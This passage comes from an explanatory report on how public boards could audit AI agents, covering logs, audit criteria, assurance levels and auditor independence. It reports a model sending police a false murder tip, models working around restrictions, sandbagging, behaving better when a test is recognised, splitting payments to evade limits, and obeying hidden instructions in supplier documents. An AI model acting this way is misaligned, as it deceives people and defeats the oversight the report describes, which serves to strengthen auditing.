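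The critics seem to have the better argument about a model that existed only in tests, but Pistillo's case is fairly strong for a model that staff already use every day. The Commission may also be able to avoid the dispute. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though this too depends on how far the research exemption reaches.

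The gap matters because companies often use their best models internally first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. After a release, officials can demand the documentation of earlier tests, but by then any harm from the unreleased version has already happened. A legislature can write access to unreleased models into the board's statute. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that California's SB 53, for example, covers internal use by requiring large developers to manage the catastrophic risks from it.

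### The records an agent must leave

Even full access helps a board little if there are no records of what the agent did. A board would need at least four kinds of record to reconstruct the forged invoice case.

An action log records what the agent did and when, what instructions it received, and what it read before acting. In this case the log should contain the full text of the invoice, because an instruction to pay at once might have been hidden in white letters on a white background.

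A record of tool calls shows each request the agent sent to another program and the reply it got. It would show that the agent requested a payment of £1,900 to a particular account, and that the payment system accepted the request without requiring a person to approve it.

Version records show which model, software, instructions and permissions were in use at the time of an incident. Without them, inspectors might test the June version of an agent that made a mistake in April, find nothing wrong and close the case.

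An agent identifier is a label that an AI agent presents to outside systems so that its actions can be matched with their records. For example, a bank might see only a payment from a letting agency, which could have come from the agency's AI agent, an employee or a thief. With an identifier, investigators could check the bank's records and the agency's log against each other. An identifier would not help much if the agent had broken into a system using someone else's password, so investigators would still need the action log.

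An agent must not be able to edit the records of its actions. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work. This reasoning is worth keeping, but it may not match the real cause of an action. If new models become harder to monitor, a record of what the agent did will be more reliable than its stated reasons.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An ordinary repair agent would probably not fall under this rule. Six months is also short for an investigation. The RubyGems incident happened in May, and the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers about its incidents in December. By then, a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost those from May.

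Keeping everything for longer would mean storing huge amounts of private text. A reasonable compromise would be to keep tool calls, versions and identifiers for several years, and the full content of messages for six months or a year. The compact records should last at least as long as the Commission's regulation allows it to impose a fine after an infringement. A board also needs the power, as soon as it learns of an incident, to order a company to preserve everything.

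### Staff as a source

Employees can tell a board what to ask for. An engineer who knows that colleagues ignored a failed test can point inspectors to a document they would not have thought to request. According to Mätzler, the AI Office launched a whistleblower tool for this purpose, as well as a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a breach through the proper channels. If a company dismisses someone who made such a report, it must prove it had another, justified reason. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on managing serious safety risks when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

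Retaliation can be hard to judge from outside. Suppose an AI company fires a safety researcher who discussed a worrying test result with an outside evaluator. The company says it fired the researcher for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the test result had nothing to do with it.

The researcher replies that talking to the evaluator was part of the job, and that the company wants to keep bad news quiet. Colleagues who watch the dispute may keep their own doubts to themselves.

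Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. An independent board with access to the messages and the rules could examine whether that happened here. The researcher may also have no protection under laws like SB 53, because a private evaluator is not a public authority. If a board relies on outside evaluators, its statute should protect staff who speak to them honestly about safety.

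Whistleblowers usually see only part of a company, and some have grievances or misunderstand what they saw. A board should therefore treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to investigate, and use its other powers to check the claims.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies reasonably fear losing trade secrets. An official with employee-level access could learn how a company trains its models, which would be valuable to its rivals. The Commission's regulation binds outside experts to confidentiality and requires them to follow security protocols. If the Commission proceeds against one company using documents from another, only named outside lawyers and experts may see the unredacted versions, and they may not share the contents with their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from them. These safeguards answer the objection well, provided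 that the officials and experts follow them.

Giving inspectors a copy of a model's weights creates another target for thieves, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Inspectors can reduce this risk by working on the company's own computers and taking no copy away. Casper and colleagues likewise suggested secure sites where auditors could examine a model without removing it.

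The power to switch off logging creates a further risk. Companies use logs to detect intruders, so a thief with an official's password might get employee-level access while logging was off. The regulation allows the logs to be off only as far as the evaluation requires. It would be safer for an independent party to keep a sealed log, which the company could read only after the evaluation or if there were signs of an intrusion.

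Privacy is the strongest objection to reading logs of real use. A tenant who tells the repair agent about an upcoming hospital stay has not agreed to tell a regulator. Removing names helps, but an address and a broken boiler may still identify someone. Inspectors can instead search the logs for particular actions, such as payments over £1,000, and open a full conversation only when they have a specific reason. In the invoice case, they would need the payment record, the invoice and the version of the agent, and could leave the tenants' messages unread.

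## Technical, legal and moral norms as audit criteria

A board needs audit criteria to assess the evidence it has access to. These are norms precise enough for the evidence to show whether a system or company met them. Few norms start out that precise. "The agent must handle other people's money responsibly" is a sensible norm for the letting agency's repair agent, but two inspectors could read the same payment log and disagree about whether the agent had followed it.

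A usable criterion specifies who must meet it, a condition an inspector can observe, the threshold for passing, and the kind of evidence accepted. For the repair agent, a board might write: "The letting agency must ensure that the agent makes no payment over £200 without a named employee's approval. The payment system's records for the past twelve months must contain no exceptions."

If the criterion named no subject, each of the four companies behind the forged invoice payment could say that it applied to one of the others. If it required only "responsible" conduct, the agency could argue that anyone would have paid such a convincing forgery. Without a threshold, nobody would know whether one unapproved payment in ten thousand counts as a failure. A threshold of zero is easy to state, but testing alone can rarely prove that it has been met. And if any evidence were acceptable, the agency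 could submit the agent's own explanation of what it did.

An agent can meet a precise criterion and still defeat its purpose. For example, an agent with a limit of £200 per payment could pay a £950 bill in five instalments of £190. A board therefore needs to record the original norm beside the criterion, and rewrite the criterion when an agent can meet one without meeting the other.

### Technical norms

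Technical norms are often the easiest to turn into audit criteria, because engineers write many of them to be checked. The best-known standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It requires a company to have an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier can check these requirements and issue a certificate.

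The certificate covers the company's procedures, not what its agents do. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often an agent may pay a forged invoice. The software firm could have a risk assessment that lists forged invoices, rates the risk as low and names the manager who accepted it, and still sell an agent that pays one forgery in five. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and eighteen months later one of its models sent a police force a false tip about a murder. This does not show that the certifier made a mistake, because certification does not guarantee that a company's models will behave well.

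Checking procedures is still worthwhile, because good test results in March offer little assurance about a new version in April if the company has no procedure for testing it. But a board should state whether it checked the procedures or the product, because customers may take a certificate for good management as proof that the product is safe.

The European harmonised standards should address the product more directly. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for high-risk AI systems, on subjects such as risk management, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act.

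The committees missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until that October. The delay was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Without a listed standard, inspectors have only the Act's own wording, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", which gives no number or test.

Even when the standards are finished, they may fit agents badly. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act treats performance as a matter of accuracy, consistency and robustness, and they find all three ill-suited to agents. Accuracy makes sense for a system that reads X-rays, because a doctor can establish whether the patient had a fracture, but there is no single right way for an agent to get a boiler repaired. Robustness, which means working properly when conditions change or someone interferes, comes closest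 to what matters but is hard to achieve.

They also worry that companies have too much influence over how standards are written and too much discretion in applying them. Some influence is unavoidable because much of the expertise is inside the companies. A board can limit the damage by sending its own engineers to the committees that write the standards and by testing behaviour the standards don't cover.

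### Legal norms and the problem of intent

Legal norms carry a legislature's authority, and courts can settle what they mean. But legislators wrote most of them for people, and many depend on a state of mind. For example, taking a parcel from a neighbour's doorstep is theft only if the taker knew it wasn't theirs. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent do not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. An inspector can observe what the repair agent did, but may have no accepted way to establish what it intended, or whether it intended anything.

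*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is manageable. Courts cannot read human minds either, so they infer intent from circumstances, and they could do the same for AI agents. A rule might state that an agent "knows" whatever information it received during the task. The user's instructions would be evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

An agent's written reasoning could also count as evidence, mostly of what the agent did recognise. If the repair agent wrote "this invoice looks forged, but paying it closes the ticket", that is good evidence that it recognised the forgery. If it wrote nothing of the kind, that is only weak evidence that it missed the forgery, because the written reasoning may leave out what drove the decision. Methods for interpreting a model's internal calculations may eventually help. O'Keefe and colleagues would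 let a court weigh all of this together, much as courts already attribute intentions to corporations despite philosophers' objections.

O'Keefe and colleagues' simplest suggestion is to ignore the state of mind and judge only the act. For example, a person commits the offence of making a false statement to obtain property only if they knew the statement was false or were reckless about it. An agent that never makes false statements when trying to obtain property complies with this law regardless of its state of mind. They suggest marking the agent's version of the offence with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human one. The agent would commit it if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

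This approach suits audits because it turns a question about minds into a condition that inspectors can observe. If inspectors looked only at the act, though, it would be stricter than the law for humans. An agent would fail for repeating a supplier's false claim, even though an employee who did so in good faith would commit no offence. This strictness is tolerable in an audit, where failing usually means that a company has to fix something, but it would be harder to defend as a basis for punishment.

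Human laws can also be too lenient for agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, a tenant who books three plumbers and cancels two causes little trouble, but ten thousand agents doing this every morning could leave a city's plumbers with empty schedules without breaking any law.

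### Whether agents should have duties of their own

Besides a way to check agents against the law, O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on the agents themselves and to require the people who build and use them to make sure they refuse illegal orders. Suppose the letting agency tells its agent to email tenants, falsely, that the council has condemned their building, so that they will move out and the owner can raise the rent. A law-following agent would refuse to send the email, even though its user ordered it to.

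Such an agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but no rights. The proposal focuses on high-stakes uses such as government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It mainly concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer, rather than the agents of 2025.

The strongest argument for requiring AI agents to obey the law is that a company could otherwise replace employees who might refuse illegal orders with agents that have no duty to refuse. A bookkeeper whose boss asks for false accounts has a personal legal duty to refuse, and may go to prison for agreeing. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a separate analysis of the proposal, traces this idea to the law of agency, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law. Without that assumption, the boss could profit from crimes by having others commit them.

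On the rival view, only people and companies should have duties, because AI systems are tools. The attacker is legally responsible for a stabbing, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could recognise a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This is a good argument for requiring safer tools, but a legislature could just as well put that requirement on the manufacturer.

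Critics also fear that treating an agent as responsible would hide the people who made the decisions. Air Canada has already tried this defence, arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. O'Keefe and colleagues also want to hold companies responsible. They describe their proposal as a complement to liability and think it matters most where liability is weak, for example because officials have legal immunity.

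In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) develop the rival view into a technical system. They would register every agent as a legal object, more like a vehicle than a driver, and tie it to at least one identified person or company. The agent would carry machine-readable legal rules, and software would check each act against them as it happened. This would help a board quickly find the company responsible for a registered agent, but an unregistered agent, or one that had copied itself, would be harder to trace.

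Blycha and colleagues also describe a lawsuit that follows the company-centred approach. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading public statements about safety. California therefore has to prove what the company knew and did, not what any model intended.

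A board can audit against the law without settling this dispute. It can use a criterion that makes the developer responsible for the agent's conduct, such as "The developer ensures that its agent refuses instructions to deceive tenants about their legal rights." Similarly, a Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable for certain injuries if their model's conduct would have amounted to negligence, a tort or a crime had an adult human of sound mind done the same.

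### Moral norms

Many of the norms people care about most are not in any technical standard or statute. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) describes a structured process for checking whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with moral principles. Such an audit can cover a system's code, its effects or the reasons for its decisions. An audit of the repair agent's effects might compare how long tenants of different ethnic backgrounds wait for a plumber.

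Mökander and Floridi later spent twelve months observing the drug company AstraZeneca before and during an ethics-based audit. The hardest problems were more practical than philosophical: deciding what the audit should cover, getting separate divisions to apply the same standards, and measuring whether anything had changed. These correspond closely to a missing subject, threshold and kind of evidence. The study covered only one company, which had volunteered, and a reluctant company would probably present further problems.

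Audits can also check whether a company's models follow the company's own published standards. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic a "constitution", which describe how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against documents of this kind. It extracted more than 100 statements about behaviour, used AI to write prompts that tested each one, and had other AI models judge the answers. Compliance differed by up to 20 percentage points between developers.

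The central test was whether a developer's own model, acting as the judge, would agree that the developer's models had followed its document. This is a modest requirement, and the developer can't easily dismiss a failure. A pass is weaker evidence, because a model and a judge from the same developer may misread a rule in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weaknesses in the specifications themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two values, such as being helpful to a business and being fair to its customers. Twelve leading models gave strongly diverging answers in over 70,000 cases. Where OpenAI's models disagreed sharply with one another, they broke the company's specification far more often.

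Some of these disagreements arose because principles contradicted each other or allowed several readings. The AI judges also disagreed fairly often about whether an answer complied. Some apparent model failures may therefore be flaws in the criteria, so a board that audits against a company's document should first check which of the document's statements an inspector can apply. Both studies also tested answers to prompts, not agents using tools, and a model that answers a question about honesty well may still fill in a form dishonestly.

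Fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, are moral norms that legislatures have already turned into law. Under Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the national bodies that protect these rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain the documentation that companies must keep on high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education. If the documents do not show whether a system infringed someone's rights, a rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

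An equality body could use this article to find out whether a hiring system rejects older applicants more often. It has the legal expertise to recognise discrimination, and the market surveillance authority can arrange the testing. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to an ordinary repair agent that kept some tenants waiting. The documents may also contain little detail until the postponed duties begin. In November 2025, the Commission proposed routing requests for documents through the market surveillance authorities. This would give companies a single contact, but rights bodies could no longer request documents from them directly.

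### Whether a public board should judge morality

Some people would accept audits against technical and legal norms but keep a public board away from moral ones. Their case rests on three premises:

1. Citizens disagree about morality.
2. The state should be neutral between its citizens' moral views.
3. Moral criteria are vague, so officials can abuse them to punish companies they dislike.

The first premise is true, and there are vivid examples of it in AI. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how this added to a wider suspicion that AI products reflect their makers' politics, and they cite research that finds many models' stated views are centre-left. But people disagree much more about some moral questions than others. Conservatives and socialists can agree that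 a banking assistant should not lie to customers about their balance. Disagreement is a reason for a board to avoid contested questions, but it does not justify avoiding moral questions altogether.

The second premise is too strong if it applies to the whole state. Laws against cruelty to animals and racial discrimination take a moral side, and few people want to repeal them for the sake of neutrality. The premise is more convincing when applied only to unelected officials, who have no mandate to choose between moral views. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly prefer law to developers' values because elected representatives approve it, courts can review it, and disputes about its meaning can be settled by an established procedure. They limit the argument to republics and do not claim that law is enough on its own.

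A board can also stay neutral by auditing a company against the promises in the company's own document. An official who checks whether "waterproof" boots keep water out needs no opinion on whether boots should be waterproof. But a company can avoid failing by promising less, so this approach works best when a law requires certain promises.

The third premise is the most serious. A US executive order of January 2025 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". An official could find an engineered social agenda in almost any training that makes a model refuse requests. Vague laws carry the same danger, however, and the remedy is to require an observable condition and a threshold for every criterion. "Do not tell users that you are human when they sincerely ask" would meet this requirement, but "Respect human dignity" would have to be made more specific.

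The three premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that a board should not choose moral norms itself but can apply precise ones that a legislature has adopted or a company has published. If it finds conduct that no such norm covers, it can describe the conduct publicly and leave the legislature to decide whether to act.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an automated test at Anthropic had the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page. The website contained no description of the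 killer, and the model had seen nobody.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip never reached investigators and that the police first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Technical, legal and moral norms lead to different verdicts on the few sentences in the tip.

An inspector looking for a technical criterion might start with the model's instructions. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company noted that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model therefore meets this criterion, unless the inspector stretches "destructive" to cover a false tip.

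An audit of Anthropic's procedures would probably go worse. The auditor would ask who had assessed the risk of letting a model act on randomly chosen live websites, and why the instructions did not mention forms. After the event, Anthropic made the kind of correction an auditor would have asked for by switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

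In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who typed the same words as the model could be guilty even if no detective read them. But it seems that nobody committed this offence as the law stands, because the statute applies to persons, which the model is not, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

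Under the approach of O'Keefe and colleagues, the model would fail if inspectors judged only the act, because it gave the police false information. It would probably also fail if they considered what it knew, since it had read the page and the page contained no description. However, the model might have treated the form as an exercise, because its task was to invent examples. A human defendant who believed the form was a dummy would be less culpable. The model's reasoning from that day might help to show whether it treated the form as an exercise, but asking it now would not.

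The moral verdict is the least ambiguous. Lying to people who are investigating a murder is wrong on almost any moral view, even if the instructions don't forbid it. The police statement referred to "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, states that Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it interacts with. Strictly, a board would need to establish whether the constitution applied to Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. But Anthropic itself reached a similar verdict. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have" among the models' unintended actions, though it describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

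The choice of norm also affects the remedy. Anthropic explained most of the actions in its report as "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip fits this explanation poorly, since no restriction blocked the model. Training a model to respect restrictions would not stop it from lying on a form that nobody had restricted.

A board could address that gap with this criterion: "The developer ensures that its models submit no false information to a public authority during testing, in any run, according to the logs of outgoing web traffic." It draws on criminal law and the ordinary moral rule against lying, but an inspector could apply it without deciding what the model knew. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have failed this criterion, although it would have passed one based on its instructions.

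## How an agentic system is audited, and by whom

Suppose a public board decides to audit an AI purchasing agent that a chain of dental clinics uses to keep its surgeries stocked with gloves, masks and filling material. The agent checks stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays the invoices. It is part of a small software firm's product and runs on a large AI company's model.

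### Planning and testing

Auditors start by setting the scope, which is everything they will examine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that auditors can be right about the part they examined and wrong about the whole. For example, they might test a company's best-known product while a customised version with wider permissions causes the trouble. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. A model that never reveals a password in conversation might still type it into a fake supplier's website. Their paper covers developers of the most advanced models, but auditors of a small product can make the same mistakes.

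The audit of the purchasing agent therefore covers the model, the software around it, its access to email and the payment system, and how the software firm and the clinics approve changes. The auditors leave out how the AI company trained the model, and will have to say so in their report.

The auditors write down the criteria before testing, so that nobody can change the pass mark after seeing the results. The clinics must ensure that a named employee approves every payment over £500. The software firm must ensure that, in at least 99% of test orders, the agent does not obey instructions hidden in suppliers' documents. It must also test every new version before customers receive it.

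The auditors then gather documents, such as the list of the agent's permissions and the firm's own test results. According to one of these documents, the agent resisted all 200 hidden instructions that the firm tried. The auditors repeat some of the tests and get the same result, but notice that every instruction was in the body of an email, so the firm never tested PDF files, which the clinics' suppliers usually use for their quotes. If the firm refused without good reason to hand over the test results, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

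For their own tests, the auditors build a copy of the clinics' purchasing system with invented suppliers and simulated money. The copy uses the same model version, instructions and spending limits as the real system, and it includes routine problems such as late replies and duplicate invoices. The auditors run 300 orders in which one supplier's PDF quote contains a hidden instruction to choose that supplier, and the agent follows the instruction in 21 of them.

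### When an agent can recognise a test

The real failure rate could be higher, because an agent may behave better in a test than at work. Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour on practice tasks, many of which look like tests. A model can therefore learn to behave well only in situations that look like tests, even without any plan to deceive. An inbox with no old messages or a supplier called "Test Supplies Ltd" may be enough to change what the agent does.

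In tests of dangerous abilities, a system may deliberately underperform to stay below a threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this "sandbagging". It is unlikely in an agent that orders gloves, but it is a serious problem for auditors testing whether a model can break into computer networks.

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real past orders with the names changed. They can also run the same order twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the agent obeyed hidden instructions in 2% of the obvious tests and 9% of the disguised ones, the second figure would be a better guide to how it behaves in real use. The agent sometimes mentions in its written reasoning that a task looks like a test, but the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

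Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at or keep the auditors' material, to prevent them from training their models on the tests. They also suggest adding distinctive marker text to the material so that auditors can later check whether a model has learned it.

None of this removes the problem entirely. The most realistic test would use live websites and real suppliers, but during a test on live websites, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

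### From the logs to the published report

Records of real use avoid the problem, because the agent was not being tested when it produced them. Auditors need more records to find rarer faults. In this case they look at six months of the clinics' payments. The agent made 212 payments over £500, and a named employee approved every one, but the timestamps show that one manager approved most of them within three seconds each. The clinics meet the criterion, but the auditors note that the approval is probably not much of a check.

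Auditors also need to know what the logs leave out. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives the example of a tool that recorded the contents of web pages but stopped reading at about eight megabytes. For 74 addresses, it stopped exactly at that limit. Such records can be authentic and still cover only the first part of a page.

The auditors find that the clinics pass on approvals. They find that the software firm fails on hidden instructions because it had 21 failures in 300 orders, or 7%, and the limit was 1%. They reach no conclusion on the testing of new versions because the firm kept no records before March.

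The companies then see a draft and can respond. Brundage and colleagues want them to be able to correct errors and add evidence, but not to negotiate the conclusion. The software firm points out that in four of the 21 failures the dishonest supplier also offered the lowest price, so the agent may have had a good reason to choose it. The auditors accept this and drop those orders, which leaves 17 failures in 296, or about 6%. The firm also says that a newer version fixes the fault. The auditors print this reply but keep the finding, because they have not tested the newer version.

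The published report states the audit's scope, what the auditors excluded and why, how confident they are, and their conclusions and reasons. It leaves out the wording of the hidden instructions that worked, since a dishonest supplier could copy it. The board keeps the full version.

Because agents keep changing, Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when any of those conditions changes. They suggest examining a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and using software to watch for changes in settings. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to affect a certificate. A new model would clearly be large enough, but a new glove supplier would not. If the clinics let the agent negotiate prices by email, the auditors could repeat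 only the tests affected by that change.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict with very different amounts of evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much readers can conclude from an audit.

A limited assurance audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of one system, read a small number of internal documents and interview key staff. They mostly accept what the company tells them. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But they could not determine whether the company follows its own policies.

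For moderate assurance, auditors spend months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can partly see how the model reaches its outputs, switch off its safeguards, and interview staff across the company. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can then conclude that the test results were genuine and that the company followed its own release rules. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a training run the company has hidden well. The audit of the purchasing agent is similar to this level, but much smaller in scale.

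High assurance requires auditors to work with a company for several years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any decision. Several accredited auditors share the work, and someone other than the company pays them. They could conclude, for example, that the company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. A company that tampered with the monitoring equipment might still fool them.

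At the highest level, the auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced visits, check the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend this level partly for a future agreement between the United States and China, under which each side would need proof that the other's companies were complying.

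They estimate, very roughly, that limited assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, moderate assurance $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they recommended limited assurance for all companies with advanced models and, soon, moderate assurance for the leading ones. They considered the highest level infeasible at the time, when outside testers rarely had more than a few weeks for testing and often had only days.

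Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But their main point, that a finding should state what the auditors took on trust, does not depend on how much auditing is done. The prices are a bigger problem for a public board. A million dollars is too much to spend on auditing an agent that orders gloves, so most agents will get a cheaper audit with a more modest conclusion.

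### Grading the auditor's independence

The assurance levels mainly describe effort and access. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* offers a protocol for grading independence as three separate questions, each scored from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor's AI share with the audited agent? | Who could have falsified the evidence unnoticed? |
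|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider, who can edit the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud host | A provider who invents records before storing them; later changes would show |
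| 3 | A regulator or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component; fixed, rule-based checks settle what they can | Only someone who has broken the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an adversary needs only one weak point. Suppose the board's inspectors search the purchasing agent's logs with an AI tool built on the same model as the agent. They score 3 for control. But a hidden instruction that fools the agent will probably fool the tool too, so they score 0 for shared technology and 0 overall. They could score higher by using another vendor's model and a simple program that matches each payment to an order and a delivery.

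If a company will not disclose which model and tools it uses, the second grade cannot be higher than 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the opinion. The protocol's provisional minimum grades are 1 on every question for low-risk systems and 2 on every question for high-risk ones. For safety-critical systems, they are 3 on control and evidence and 2 on shared technology. A high grade means that the audit had few ways of being compromised, not that the system is safe.

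Some simple probability shows why shared technology matters. Suppose the agent and the auditor's AI each miss a certain kind of fault with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss the fault is then

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, both miss only 1% when their misses are unrelated, but 10% when their misses are perfectly correlated, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Earlier research found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, the agent and the auditor would both miss about 5% of faults. Adding more auditors of the same kind would help little, because *n* auditors with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so even a thousand would be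 equivalent to fewer than three.

The protocol's worked example compares two ways of auditing a purchasing system. An outside firm using the same model family as the audited agent would find and report about 9% of the faults it is worst at catching. An in-house team with different technology and tamper-proof records would find and report about 52%. These figures are calculated from assumptions, not measured. They assume, among other things, that outside auditors report 90% of the faults they find even though the audited company pays them. The best evidence on whether auditors paid this way are that honest comes from factories in India.

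### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably never taken the measurements.

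Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Two industrial regions had 473 plants that were required to hire a private auditor. The researchers moved a randomly chosen half of these plants to a new system for two years and left the others in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

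In the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, and many of these were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. False passes were 80% less likely in the new system. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two, so the new rules had made the same auditors more honest.

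Six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported their pollution accurately.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would attract customers despite the back-checks. An auditor whom the regulator assigns but underpays may skip the measurements.

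The assumption that company-paid auditors report 90% of the faults they find looks optimistic compared with these results. If 29% of all readings were false passes, auditors must have passed at least 29% of the readings that were really over the limit. The comparison is not exact, because auditors who never took a measurement had found nothing to report.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But the conflict of interest is much the same in AI, and a board could copy most of the remedy by assigning auditors, paying them from a levy on companies, and having someone else repeat a fifth of their tests. Repeating a test may even be easier in AI, because a company can keep an exact copy of the model and software that the auditors tested, whereas the smoke that an auditor measured has blown away by the time of the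 back-check.

The remedy works best when auditors report a number that can be checked. Two honest auditors will get similar figures for how often the purchasing agent obeys hidden instructions, but they may disagree about whether an AI company's safety plan is adequate. Paying them to agree with a second opinion on the plan would reward caution more than accuracy.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. By contrast, according to Brundage and colleagues, the specialist organisations that test the most advanced AI models probably had only a few hundred employees doing this work in early 2026. A board that drew lots among four or five such organisations would often pick one that already worked for the company being audited.

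The plants in Gujarat knew in advance when the auditors were coming, and could have run their filters just for the visit. An agent that recognises a test poses the same problem, and a back-check that repeats the test will not reveal it. Accurate reports also mattered in Gujarat because the regulator could disconnect a plant's electricity. An AI company may not change anything if nobody can act on the audit.

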